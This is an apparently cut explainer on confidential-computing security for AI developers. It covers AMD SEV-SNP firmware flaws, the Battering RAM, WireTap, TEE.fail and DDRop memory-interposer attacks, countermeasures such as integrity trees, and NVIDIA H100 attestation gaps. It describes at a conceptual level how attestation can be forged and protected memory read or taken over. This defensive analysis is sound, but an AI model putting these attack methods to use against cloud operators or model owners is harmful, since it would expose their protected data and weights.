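The general rule for checking a configuration written by another party is to lock it, read it, and then decide whether to accept it. The decision must use the values read after the lock, because an earlier copy, such as a map built early in start-up, may describe routes that no longer exist. The lock must last as long as the protection that depends on it, and only a restart that repeats the check should be able to release it.

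### AMD's response

The group reported the flaw on August 3, 2025, and AMD acknowledged it eleven days later. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), published on April 14, lists it as CVE-2025-54510 and attributes it to "a missing lock verification" in the security processor's firmware, which matches the first repair. The bulletin mentions no change to the order in which the fabric applies its routes.

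| Processors | Fixed Platform Initialization firmware | Release date | Minimum SNP version in the attestation report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 (Zen 3) | Milan PI 1.0.0.J | December 2, 2025 | 29, plus a mitigation bit |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 (Zen 4) | Genoa PI 1.0.0.H | December 15, 2025 | 28 |
| EPYC 9005 (Zen 5) | Turin PI 1.0.0.8 | November 26, 2025 | 5 |

The bulletin's summary mentions only "some Zen 5-based products", but AMD also released fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4. Operators of those machines should install the update too.

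AMD scored the flaw 5.9 out of 10, citing a high risk to the integrity of guests and none to their confidentiality. That is hard to reconcile with the debug-mode experiment, which let the hypervisor read all of a CVM's memory. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-54510* describes the flaw as a threat to the confidentiality of guest data, which is the more serious risk for an AI developer whose model weights pass through a CVM.

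The last column of the table matters most to a remote customer. For the routing fix on Zen 4 and Zen 5, the bulletin lists no bit like the one for the alias check, so the customer has to infer from the version number alone that the firmware checks the lock. A verifier that does not enforce the minimum version could accept a machine still vulnerable to Fabricked.

The public bulletin came more than four months after the Zen 5 fix. Schlüter and colleagues point out that disclosure is awkward in confidential computing because cloud companies have to install the fix before the public learns of the flaw, but customers use this technology so that they don't have to trust those companies.

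### Routes that moved after the check

Locking one set of routes left others open. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde studied six units with adjustable addresses inside AMD's processors, including the power management unit. The hypervisor could still change those addresses while SEV-SNP was running. The security processor mapped them once and never checked whether they had changed.

The hypervisor could make a unit overlap ordinary memory, so that the security processor's writes to that memory went to the unit instead. AMD ranks requests from 0, the most privileged, to 7. The main cores' ordinary requests have level 7, and the units ignored many of the cores' writes. The security processor used level 0 even for routine jobs the hypervisor requested.

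The researchers used this to turn off the checks on devices' memory access on both Zen 4 and Zen 5. A graphics card controlled by the hypervisor could then change a CVM's record. Forged attestation again succeeded every time, and turning on debug mode took an average of 2.04 tries over 100,000 runs.

Here the security processor's writes reached a working part of the chip instead of vanishing as they did in Fabricked. AMD (2026) attributes two flaws, CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972, to missing lock bits. It scores the second 8.5 because an attacker might be able to run code on the security processor itself, which would be worse than what the experiments showed. On a machine where that happened, a customer could not rely on any later check or signature.

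Giersfeld and colleagues propose locking the units' addresses before any untrusted code runs. This would work well for registers that trusted code can fill in by itself. The ordinary device routes depend on the board, so they can be locked only after untrusted firmware has written them, and the security processor then has to read what was written. In both cases AMD would need a complete list of the registers that affect routing, and the researchers warn that the public lists may leave some out.

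They also suggest that the security processor run routine jobs with lower privileges, and that the hardware send requests labelled as memory requests only to memory. The second change would also have stopped Fabricked, and it is the most thorough repair because it does not depend on finding every register.

The firmware versions that fix Fabricked on AMD's main server processors also fix these flaws. The bulletin originally gave attestation values for these fixes too, but AMD removed them on September 24, 2026. A machine that meets the minimum version for Fabricked may well have the other fixes, but AMD no longer publishes a value that a remote customer could use to confirm this.

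### A gap while the table is being written

RMPocalypse needs no change to the board firmware, so the software adversary can carry it out. It depends on the delay before the processor's caches pass writes on to memory.

While the security processor fills in the reverse map table, two barriers, one at the main cores and one at the memory controller, are supposed to block other writes to it. Afterwards, the security processor lifts the barrier at the memory controller, and the cores begin to enforce the table's rules.

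| Stage | Protection at the cores | Protection at the memory controller |
|---|---|---|
| Before the table exists | None | None |
| While the security processor writes it | Planned, but not working | Barrier closed |
| After it is finished | Access rules in force | Barrier open |

Because the first barrier did not work, a core could place a write to the table in its cache during the second stage. The memory controller would have rejected the write if it had arrived during that stage. But if the write stayed in the cache until the third stage, nothing checked it when it left, because the memory controller's barrier was open by then and the cores apply the access rules only when a write enters the cache.

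Schlüter and Shinde found the cause by elimination. AMD's documents and source comments first led them to suspect that the caches and the security processor had different views of memory, but an experiment on a Zen 3 machine made this unlikely. They then sent writes that bypassed the caches. None got through, so the barrier at the memory controller worked. Writes through the cache survived, so the remaining explanation was the missing barrier at the cores.

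The attack worked on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5. On the Zen 5 machine, starting SEV-SNP took 234 milliseconds. A single write during that time was enough to take over the table, because one of the table's entries protects the page that contains it. The researchers could then forge attestation, turn on debug mode, return a CVM's registers to an earlier state and insert their own code.

The group reported the flaw, now listed as CVE-2025-0033, in February 2025. According to MiTAC Computing's *Security Center* (2025), a server maker's list of security notices, AMD reproduced the flaw, attributed it to a race condition (an error that depends on timing) and released fixes. The project's website, *RMPocalypse* (2025), nevertheless calls the attack deterministic because the malicious write always succeeds.

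One repair is a working barrier at the cores, where the later checks also act. Another is to empty the caches after the new rules take effect but before the barrier at the memory controller opens, so that the barrier rejects any leftover writes. Schlüter and Shinde call this the easiest fix in principle. In the published source code, however, the security processor relies on the cores to empty their own caches and only checks that they did, which suggests that the hypervisor's software would also have to change.

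A lock must cover every way of changing the protected data, including writes that have been issued but have not yet arrived.

### What is public about Intel's checks

Intel's design has no separate security processor for these checks. According to Schlüter and colleagues, Intel supplies signed, platform-specific modules that run on the main cores with MCHECK, a routine that resembles microcode (the processor's built-in code for carrying out complicated instructions). The modules and MCHECK verify that the board firmware has set up the machine correctly before SGX or TDX protects anything.

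| | AMD | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the board firmware? | No | No |
| What checks the setup | Firmware on a separate security processor | Signed modules and MCHECK on the main cores |
| Public details of routing | Partial documentation and open-source start-up code | None that the researchers could find |
| Public details of the checks | Source code of an older SEV firmware version for Zen 4 | Their general purpose, but not the code |

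The ETH Zurich group could study AMD's checks but not Intel's, because only AMD has published much of the relevant material. That material still had large gaps. The security processor's operating system is closed source, and the source code AMD did publish was version 1.55.25, while the machines in the Zen 5 experiments ran 1.55.44. The researchers also had to reverse-engineer the board firmware to find where it requested the lock.

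Google's security researchers have reviewed both makers' designs. According to Schlüter and Shinde, Google's 2022 review of SEV-SNP found several severe flaws and suggested checking the reverse map table periodically. It also proposed the debug-mode attack that Fabricked later carried out, so the weak protection of the CVM's record was known three years earlier. Periodic checks would have made these attacks harder but not impossible, because an adversary could change the table between checks.

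Schlüter and colleagues report that Google's 2023 review of TDX considered malicious board firmware and found no weakness there. The review also named the lack of specifications and source code as an obstacle to judging TDX's security. The result is some evidence in Intel's favour, but a customer can't learn from it which registers the modules check, or whether the modules lock those registers before reading them.

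Intel's arrangement may avoid one of AMD's problems. AMD's security processor reached memory through device routes that untrusted firmware could change, but the main cores were unaffected. Code that runs on the main cores might therefore be safe from this kind of misrouting. This is only a guess, since it assumes Intel's connections handle the cores' requests as AMD's do.

An AI developer who rents a protected DGX B300 depends on Intel's design, which is less documented than AMD's. No one has published a routing attack on Intel's TDX, but that is weak evidence that TDX resists such attacks, because the researchers who found three ways around AMD's checks had too little information to look for one on Intel's. Intel could help by disclosing which registers its modules check, when they lock each one, and whether they read it again afterwards.

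## Hardware that changes its behaviour after the boot checks

Locking a setting before reading it prevents later changes to that setting, but added hardware can still change what the machine does while every register keeps its approved value. An interposer between the processor and a memory module can pass all traffic unaltered during start-up, so that the alias check succeeds. An hour later it can begin interfering with the traffic, and the attestation report will still record that the check succeeded.

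Researchers published three interposer attacks in autumn 2025 and a fourth in September 2026. In each, the attacker physically accesses the machine once, to insert a device, and does everything else through the host's software. An active device alters memory traffic, while a passive one only records it.

| Attack | Memory | Type | Cost | What the device does | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
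| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Active | About $50 | Creates memory aliases on command | Read and write access to SGX memory |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Passive | Under $1,000 | Records encrypted traffic | Theft of an SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Passive | Under $1,000 | Records encrypted traffic | Theft of attestation keys, exposure of SEV-SNP data |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Active | $159 in parts | Makes chosen writes disappear | Control of TDX memory, forged reports |

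### Aliases that appear after boot

Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham and shares several authors with BadRAM. BadRAM changed a module's record of its own size, so the aliases already existed when the machine started. The Battering RAM device can switch its aliases on and off. If they stay off during start-up, the machine passes both Intel's alias check and the one AMD added after BadRAM, and AMD's ALIAS_CHECK_COMPLETE bit reads 1. KU Leuven says in a statement that the device costs less than 50 euros and concludes that the fixes for BadRAM left the underlying hardware exposed.

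Both checks relied on the link between addresses and memory cells staying the same until the next restart, but on a machine with this device, the link changes before then.

According to Intel, the researchers gained arbitrary read and write access to memory that SGX protects. Two features of Intel's design help explain why. The owner bit cannot detect an alias between two protected areas, so Intel relied on the boot check to catch those. SGX also encrypts all its protected memory with a single key, so encrypted data from one protected program will decrypt correctly if it appears at the same address in another.

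The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes AMD's reverse map table as a defence against the hypervisor. The table does not help much against an interposer either, because it checks requests inside the processor and the interposer acts on the wires outside, after the processor has approved the request.

### Why repeated ciphertexts leak

A passive device cannot create an alias or change a bit. WireTap and TEE.fail succeeded because of how server processors encrypt memory.

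The processor divides each 64-byte unit of memory into four blocks of 16 bytes and encrypts each one separately, using a key and the block's address. The encryption is *deterministic*, which means that the same content at the same address always gives the same encrypted result, or ciphertext, as long as the key stays the same. Suppose a program writes 0s and 1s to two addresses, and an observer sees only the last column of this table:

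| Write | Address | Content | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 0 | 58 |
| Second | A | 1 | 23 |
| Third | A | 0 | 58 |
| Fourth | B | 0 | 91 |
| Fifth | A | 1 | 23 |

The observer can tell that the first and third writes had the same content. If the observer also knows that the first was 0 and the second was 1, they can work out the third and fifth. The fourth remains secret because the observer needs a separate dictionary for address B.

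Such a dictionary is practical only if a block has few possible contents. A random 128-bit key fills a whole block and has 2^128 possible values, too many to list. But a program that calculates with a key may process it in small pieces and store intermediate results that each have only a few possible values. If each result reveals one bit of the key, a two-entry dictionary and 128 observations would be enough to recover it.

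Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used this weakness in their WireTap attack to recover an attestation key from SGX. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the device used in the attack can be built from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000. An earlier attack, described in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019), relied only on memory addresses, which leave the processor unencrypted, and inferred secrets from the order in which a program accessed those addresses.

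Researchers at the same universities then extended WireTap to DDR5. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) link the weakness to the move of trusted execution environments from PC hardware to server processors, which changed how the underlying protection works. Intel's announcement about the attack, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), covers the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 family.

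Both attacks break the assumption that an outsider will see the encrypted memory at most once, because an interposer lets an attacker observe the same addresses repeatedly. Intel writes that this kind of encryption works best when that assumption holds, such as when a thief removes the modules from a machine that has just lost power.

*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a press account of the three 2025 attacks, attributes all of them to deterministic encryption. That explanation fits WireTap and TEE.fail better than Battering RAM. Randomized encryption, which uses a random value to produce a different ciphertext each time, would stop an observer from matching ciphertexts to known data. But the processor would have to store the random value to decrypt the data later. If it stored the value beside the data, an attacker could restore old copies of both, and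 the old data would still decrypt.

### What a stolen attestation key is worth

Passive reading is a poor way to steal a model's weights directly. A 16-byte block holds eight two-byte weights, which have far too many possible combinations to list in a dictionary. The attestation key is a more useful target because a thief can use it to obtain the weights from their owner.

Suppose an AI developer releases the key to its encrypted weights only to a machine with a valid attestation report. A thief with a stolen signing key can forge that report on an unprotected computer, using an ordinary program that copies in the developer's nonce and the expected measurements and signs the result. Only the revocation check can expose the forgery, and only after the manufacturer learns of the theft and revokes the signing key's certificate.

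Asking for more reports does not help, since the thief can sign as many as the developer wants. Restarting or repairing the original server does not help either, because the thief can use the copied key without it. Passive reading leaves no trace in the data. After a theft is discovered, the verifier may not know when it happened, and may have to distrust every report signed with that key since someone it trusts last inspected the machine.

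The stolen key can also come from a machine outside the cluster. A thief could buy a server, take as long as necessary to extract its key, and then use the key to pose as a cloud company's machine. This would work against a verifier that accepts any genuine Intel processor. A verifier can prevent it by accepting only a list of known machines, unless the thief extracts the key from a machine on that list.

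This also undermines NVIDIA's GPU protection, which relies on a confidential virtual machine on the host. An attacker can present a forged CPU attestation report alongside a genuine report from a different GPU.

### Writes that never arrive

Until 2026, DDR5 offered some protection against active devices. Its command format differs from DDR4's, which makes Battering RAM's aliasing method impractical. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that gets past this obstacle by making the memory module discard a write without the processor detecting it. The group, from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, put the cost of parts for one device at $159, excluding research and assembly.

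The effect resembles Fabricked, but here the writes disappear outside the chip. The old contents stay in the memory cell and still decrypt normally.

The researchers used the missing writes to take over a page table on Intel's TDX. TDX encrypts the page tables of confidential virtual machines and lets only trusted firmware, called the TDX module, change them. When the module prepares a new page table, it first fills it with empty entries. If those writes disappear, the table keeps whatever was there before, which the attacker can arrange to be useful. The takeover worked every time and let a virtual machine owned by the attacker reach any physical address in the server.

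The attacker's next step depends on which of two protection modes the operator chose. Under the default, *logical integrity*, the attacker can damage another customer's encrypted control record, and each attempt has a 50% chance of switching on debug mode, as in Fabricked. The hypervisor can then copy the customer's memory in readable form and restore the original record. The customer's virtual machine keeps running, and its attestation status does not change.

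Under the stronger mode, *cryptographic integrity*, the attacker cannot tamper with another customer's memory in this way, but can still forge a report. The attacker starts a virtual machine with any software in it, then uses the corrupted page table to replace that machine's launch measurement with the measurement of a program the customer trusts. The TDX module then signs a report containing the false measurement.

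Unlike the attacker in WireTap, this one never obtains the signing key. Removing the device and restarting the server should therefore make the server's reports trustworthy again, whereas a stolen key lets an attacker forge reports until the manufacturer revokes it. Reports signed while the device was in place remain suspect.

The DDRop device is also harder to detect than the one in TEE.fail. According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, earlier DDR5 devices had to slow the memory down to suit second-hand laboratory equipment. Trusted start-up code might have detected this by comparing the memory's speed with its rated speed. DDRop runs at full speed, so that comparison would not reveal it.

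*New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes DDRop as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, while *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* (SC Media) calls its effect on SEV-SNP more limited. Neither platform checks that data read from memory is current, so both are exposed in principle.

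### What the makers promise

AMD and Intel do not dispute the experiments. They say that their products never promised to withstand such attacks.

AMD responded to Battering RAM with a notice that it would not fix aliasing by someone with access to the motherboard. It gave the same answer to TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel says that Battering RAM and WireTap are beyond what its memory encryption can protect against, a limit it had stated in 2021, and that it will not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel kept this position after TEE.fail. According to SC Media, both companies also place DDRop outside their threat models.

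Intel's technical paper of April 2026 sets out the limits more plainly than most product descriptions do. Against software attacks, it promises confidentiality, integrity and protection from replay in both modes. Against physical attacks, the promises are much weaker:

| Property under physical attack | Logical integrity (default) | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Partial | Partial |
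| Integrity | No | Partial |
| Protection from replay | No | No |

DDRop, published five months later, closely fits this table, which gave no reason to expect either mode to detect a missing write.

The researchers reply that customers buy these products to protect their data from the company that runs the machine, and that company can open the server whenever it likes. De Meulemeester and colleagues also warn that a technician or contractor may have a key to the rack, someone may plant a device while the hardware is in transit, and law enforcement may compel a company to let it in. According to the press account of the 2025 attacks, unclear messages from the makers have probably led customers to misjudge what they are buying.

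The makers describe their technical papers accurately. Those papers assume an adversary who controls the host's software but never touches the hardware, which is a good model of a network intruder but a poor model of a dishonest operator. An AI developer that fears only the intruder can still rely on these products, but one that fears the operator needs something else to prevent the operator from physically accessing the memory.

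After Fabricked, AMD published patched firmware versions that a verifier could require. Interposer attacks are not treated as flaws, so there is no patched version to require, and a machine containing an interposer can meet every published requirement.

### Repeating the alias check

The most obvious remedy for a check that ends too early is to run it again. Repeating the full check on a running machine would erase the workload, but the machine can test pairs of addresses. It saves the contents of two blocks, checks whether writing to one changes the other, and then restores the contents.

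For 1 TiB of memory, a test of 34 pairs with six memory operations each would take about 20 microseconds, plus the time to clear those blocks from the caches. Running it a hundred times a second would use only 0.2% of one core's time.

The chance of detection depends on how many times the attack needs to use the alias. Suppose the device turns on an alias for 10 milliseconds at a time and the check runs once a second at random moments, so each use has about a 1% chance of detection. The check would catch an attack that needs 100 uses 63% of the time, but would almost always miss one that needs a single use. Checking a hundred times a second would catch most single-use attacks, unless the device aliases only a few chosen pages that the check never tests, or the attacker can tell when a check is coming.

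Repeated checks do nothing against passive reading, and they detect missing writes only if the device happens to drop one of the test writes. The Battering RAM method is impractical on DDR5, so repeated checks there would mostly guard against an attack that current servers already resist.

### Codes that detect changes

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short number that the processor computes from data and a secret key and stores beside the data. When the processor reads the data, it computes the code again and checks that it matches the stored one. In a toy version, the code is 7 × value + address, where 7 is the secret key. If the processor writes the value 3 to address 5, the code is 26. An attacker who changes the 3 to a 4 would also have to change the code to 33, which they cannot calculate without the key.

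Now suppose the processor writes 8 to the same address, with the code 61, but a device drops the write. The old value 3 and its code 26 are still there and still match, so a MAC, which detects altered data, cannot by itself detect that this data is old.

Intel's cryptographic integrity mode uses a 28-bit MAC for each 64-byte unit of memory. The processor calculates the MAC from the encrypted data, the owner bit, a secret key, and a value that depends on the address and the virtual machine's key. A random guess has about a 1 in 268 million chance of being right. Repeated guessing is also risky, because the processor shuts down TDX's protected mode if the TDX module reads a block that fails the check.

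Intel recommends this mode as extra protection against alias attacks like Battering RAM. An alias lets the host's software write to a protected cell through a second address, but the software controls only the data. The memory controller computes the integrity code with a key that isn't the protected virtual machine's, so the next protected read fails. Dropping a write defeats this defence because the old data and its code both stay in the cell. The mode also leaves the encryption deterministic, so it does not stop passive reading.

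The mode takes no extra memory or bandwidth, but Intel stores the code in the space for error correction, which leaves less room to repair ordinary faults. In a cluster with 18,432 memory modules, that could mean more interrupted jobs, though Intel gives no failure rate. The mode is available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. It is not the default, so a customer who wants it has to ask the operator to switch it on, and needs evidence that the operator has done so.

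Software can partly defend against passive reading without new hardware. Intel suggests mixing random data into sensitive blocks and changing it at every write. Random data chosen only once would enlarge the attacker's dictionary of ciphertexts but not eliminate it. If half of each 16-byte block were new random data, every possible content of the other half would have 2^64 ciphertexts, but the block would hold half as much. That is practical for the few programs that handle attestation keys but hardly for a model.

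### Counters in a tree

To recognize old data, the processor can keep a counter for every block, raise it by one at each write and include it in the MAC. In the toy version, the code becomes 7 × value + 3 × counter + address, with both multipliers secret. The first write, of the value 3, has the code 29. The second, of the value 8, raises the counter to 2. If a device drops the second write, the processor reads back 3 with the code 29. It detects the missing write because the code for the value 3 and a counter of 2 should be 32.

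The counters need protection too. There are too many to fit in the processor, and if they are kept in ordinary memory, an attacker can restore an old counter along with the old data. An *integrity tree* solves this by protecting groups of counters with another layer of counters, and those with another, until the last layer is small enough to keep inside the chip. To pass off old data as current, the attacker would have to restore an old value at every layer, including the one inside the chip, which they cannot change.

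The original SGX worked this way. It also mixed the counter into the encryption, so the same content gave a different ciphertext at every write, which defeats the dictionaries used by WireTap and TEE.fail. Such a tree detects aliases and replay and hides the contents from a passive observer, but addresses remain visible. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* notes that no existing product can hide them, because standard memory modules don't support encrypted addresses. It also cites a suggestion that an observer could tell two database queries apart by the addresses they use.

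The price grows with the memory. Suppose each 64-byte piece of the tree holds eight counters and their code:

| | 256 MiB (about the most early SGX protected) | 1 TiB |
|---|---|---|
| 64-byte blocks to protect | 4.2 million | 17.2 billion |
| Layers in the tree | 8 | 12 |
| Extra reads for one block, at worst | 8 | 12 |
| Memory for the counters | 37 MiB | 146 GiB |
| Memory for the data's codes, at 8 bytes each | 32 MiB | 128 GiB |

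The processor needs all of the extra reads when only the top layer of the tree is inside the chip. Caching recently checked parts of the tree reduces the number of reads, because the processor can stop when it reaches one of those parts. But the cache will rarely hold the parts needed for a program that jumps around a terabyte of memory, and each write also has to update the tree. In slides on BadRAM, De Meulemeester and colleagues list strong cryptography as one of two principled countermeasures, and note that Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned it.

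A smaller tree that covers only page tables and control records might recover much of the benefit, because DDRop gained control through these structures and they take up little space. With 8 bytes for each 4 KiB page, the page tables for 1 TiB of memory need about 2 GiB, and a tree for them would need about 0.3 GiB of counters. This should stop both the debug-mode attack and the forged report. A device could still give a virtual machine old versions of its own data, which might, for example, restore a password that the customer had changed.

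### Memory inside the package

The other principled countermeasure in the BadRAM slides is to build the memory into the same package as the processor. This puts the wires that an interposer would tap inside the package, so an attacker has to open it to alias, replay or read memory. The design makes access difficult but does not detect interference, and it does not slow the memory. GPU memory is already packaged this way, which is why the interposer attacks target the host's memory modules.

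According to the same slides, such memory is inflexible and limited in size. The owner can't add more later or replace one faulty part. A DGX B300 has up to 4 TB of host memory on removable modules. Moving all of it into packages would take about 1.7 times as much built-in memory as its eight GPUs have together (2.3 TB). An operator could instead run only the most sensitive work, such as the programs that receive keys and sign reports, on processors with built-in memory.

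### Guarded premises

Locks, cameras and escorts can keep all these devices out without reducing the machine's speed or capacity. They protect against visitors, couriers and most employees. But the operator usually employs the guards, so a customer who distrusts the operator gains little unless someone independent watches the site.

Inspection can help, because anyone who opens the server and knows what to look for can see a separate board between a module and its slot. At ten minutes per server, inspecting a 576-server cluster would take 96 hours, and the servers would probably have to be off. An inspector could easily miss a device hidden inside a memory module, which is one of the supply-chain routes that De Meulemeester and colleagues warn about.

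Intel proposes using attestation to show who controls a machine. Owners would identify which platform certificates they hold, and customers could accept only machines that belong to a company whose premises they trust. This check would reject a key stolen from a second-hand server. It would not show that the company's physical security was working, or that the company itself had not added a device.

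Hardware that detects tampering could make the customer less dependent on the guards. In November 2026, AMD announced versions of its Versal chips with a second layer of silicon bonded to the back. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* reports that sensors in this layer monitor for physical attacks, and that the chip will not boot if someone removes the layer. AMD does not expect samples until the second half of 2027 and does not call the chips tamper-proof. Versal chips are not server processors, but chips that customers can adapt for uses such as defence systems and data-centre networking. The sensors protect the silicon itself, so the same design on a server CPU would probably not detect an interposer in a memory slot.

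## How a GPU proves its firmware and configuration

An interposer in a memory slot cannot reach the memory inside an NVIDIA H100's package. However, the GPU has its own firmware, security processors and settings, and the server's operator can change some of those settings. An AI developer therefore needs separate evidence that the GPU is genuine, runs approved firmware and has its protection switched on.

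### How an H100 starts

Up to four small processors take part in a secure start-up. The table follows the order that an NVIDIA engineer gave in reply to a question on the company's forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*

| Processor | What authenticates its firmware | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| External root of trust (on some boards) | Its own permanent boot code | Authenticates the FSP's firmware |
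| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | The external root of trust, then the FSP's permanent boot code | Authenticates the first part of the GSP's firmware |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | The FSP checks the first part, which checks the rest | Manages the GPU and starts SEC2 |
| Secure processor (SEC2) | Not documented | Checks and decrypts commands and data from the customer's virtual machine |

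The external root of trust is a Microchip controller on the GPU's board. It controls the flash chip that stores the GPU's firmware and approves firmware updates. The FSP's boot code also checks the same firmware, so someone who alters the flash has to defeat checks on two separate chips. The controller can also answer SPDM requests about itself and the flash without using the host's software. Its certificates lead back to NVIDIA, and NVIDIA does not support certificates from anyone else, so this chip gives a customer no evidence independent of NVIDIA.

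The FSP starts as soon as the GPU has power and does not depend on the host CPU, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. When NVIDIA's driver loads, it gives the FSP the location of the GSP's first firmware image, along with a hash, a public key and a signature.

The image is in ordinary host memory, which the hypervisor can change. According to Gu and colleagues, the FSP copies the image before it verifies the signature. If it verified the image first, the hypervisor could swap the image before the copy. Reading a routing table before locking it creates the same problem.

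The public key arrives with the signature, so the check works only if the FSP also confirms that the key belongs to NVIDIA. The kernel documentation doesn't describe that step, but *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), an NVIDIA white paper, states that NVIDIA signs all the firmware on the GPU and that the GPU verifies it before running it.

The role of SEC2 is less clear. The Linux kernel documentation describes no role for it in starting the GSP on the H100 or on Blackwell, the next generation. But Gu and colleagues think NVIDIA's driver code suggests that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell, which would reverse the order in the table.

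Public accounts also disagree about which processor handles attestation. A 2023 NVIDIA talk names the FSP, NVIDIA's patents name SEC2, and the forum reply states that part of the GSP's firmware signs the report. Gu and colleagues see no security difference between the FSP and SEC2, because both are inside the trusted part of the GPU. That is reasonable for a customer who trusts all of NVIDIA's firmware, but an auditor assessing how much code could misuse the signing key would need to know which processor is used.

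The operator switches on the GPU's confidential mode, which takes effect at the next reset. During that reset, the GPU blocks access to its memory until its firmware has erased it, so the next customer cannot read the previous customer's data. The firmware also sets up a firewall that blocks the host from accessing the protected memory and most of the GPU's control registers.

A developer mode uses the same encryption but leaves the performance counters on, which could reveal what a program is doing. The attestation report shows when this mode is on, and a verifier should then withhold real data and weights.

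### The GPU's keys and certificates

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a different private key into each H100's fuses, tiny circuits that can change only once. Nertney writes that NVIDIA keeps the matching public key and destroys every other copy of the private one, but a customer cannot check this.

At each full reset, the GPU derives a second key pair, the attestation key, from a fused secret and firmware measurements, much as a DICE device does. The permanent key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which then signs the reports.

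Five certificates connect the report to NVIDIA. The GPU supplies the first two, for the attestation key and the permanent device key. The driver supplies the other three: the certificate of the provisioner (the NVIDIA authority that signs device certificates), a model certificate and NVIDIA's root certificate.

The verifier discards the root certificate from the driver and uses its own copy, because an altered driver could present a complete chain of false certificates, including the root. The verifier also checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain. At a site with no outside connection, customers can check reports locally, but Nertney warns that their revocation data may be out of date.

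### Comparing 64 measurements with NVIDIA's values

An H100 report has 64 measurement records, each with a hash of firmware or configuration. It also lists the driver version and the version of the VBIOS, the firmware in the flash chip on the GPU's board. The verifier uses these versions to download two manifests, signed lists of reference values. Each manifest has its own certificate chain, and the verifier again relies on its own copy of the root certificate.

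According to NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide*, all driver and VBIOS manifests for the H100's generation, called Hopper, and for Blackwell use the same XML format. A manifest can allow more than one value for a record. With three-digit hashes in place of real ones, part of a comparison might look like this:

| Record | Value in the report | Driver manifest allows | VBIOS manifest allows | Result |
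|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | No entry | 412 or 418 | Match |
| 2 | 275 | 275 | No entry | Match |
| 3 | 638 | 221 | No entry | Mismatch |

One mismatch is enough for the verifier to conclude that the GPU is not in the expected state. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a list of the results a verifier returns, also includes whether each manifest's version matches the GPU's and whether both manifests have an active entry for the same record. If both did, it would be unclear which entry was right.

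NVIDIA can also revoke a manifest, which lets it withdraw an old driver or VBIOS version that has a known flaw but still has a valid signature. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users to switch versions when a revocation check shows that theirs is no longer usable.

A customer can run the verifier inside the confidential virtual machine (CVM) or use NVIDIA's remote service. In the 2023 design, the remote service stores each nonce for 24 hours with a hash of the GPU's public key, and rejects any repeat. However, each server stores only the nonces it has handled, so another server might accept an old report. The customer's software should therefore compare the nonce in the result with the one it generated. If all checks pass, the customer can mark the GPU as ready, and the GPU will then run programs.

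The 64 records are harder to interpret because the GPU manifests use names such as "Measurement_1", which don't indicate what NVIDIA measured. A customer whose GPU fails on record 12 cannot tell from the manifest whether the cause was firmware, a fuse or a setting. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* has a table explaining each record for the company's network cards.

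A GPU has too many registers and too much memory for NVIDIA to publish reference values for every possible state, so the company measures only a selection of registers that matter most for security. Without a public list of these registers, outsiders cannot judge whether the selection leaves out something important.

### The driver is missing from the GPU's report

A passing report does not show that the driver is genuine, even though one of the manifests is for the driver. One NVIDIA user changed the driver's kernel module, the part that runs inside the operating system. The altered module loaded, and the GPU still passed attestation.

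According to a reply to the question *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the driver package includes firmware for the GPU's small processors. After the driver loads this firmware, the GPU measures it along with the VBIOS and the fuses. The GPU's report does not cover the driver code that runs on the CPU.

This is a serious gap because the driver in the CVM negotiates the secret that protects all traffic with the GPU. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys derived from this secret. An altered driver could give them to the host, and the GPU would still produce valid reports because its own firmware and settings would be correct.

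The CPU's report therefore has to cover the driver, but it may do so only indirectly. A CVM's launch measurement covers the contents the CVM starts with, and the operating system may load the driver from disk later. In that case, the measured start-up code has to check the operating system, which has to check the driver. The user suggested two Linux features for checking the driver, one that measures files as the system uses them and one that verifies a whole disk.

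Schambach and colleagues extended this chain to the AI software. In their design, the CVM's firmware measures the guest operating system, including a kernel module they added. That module requests the GPU's attestation and then hashes the running AI application. A separate service releases decryption keys only if the reports for the CVM, the GPU and the application all meet the customer's policy.

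| What the customer wants to know | Does the GPU's report cover it? |
|---|---|
| The chip is a genuine NVIDIA GPU | Yes, through the certificate chain |
| The GPU's firmware is an approved version | Yes |
| Confidential mode is on | Yes |
| The driver on the CPU is unaltered | No, this needs the CPU's report and checks inside the CVM |
| The right model and software are running | No, this needs measurements inside the CVM |
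| The host's memory passed an alias check | No, this needs the CPU's report |
| The approved firmware has no flaws | No |

### What the IBM and Ohio State group tested

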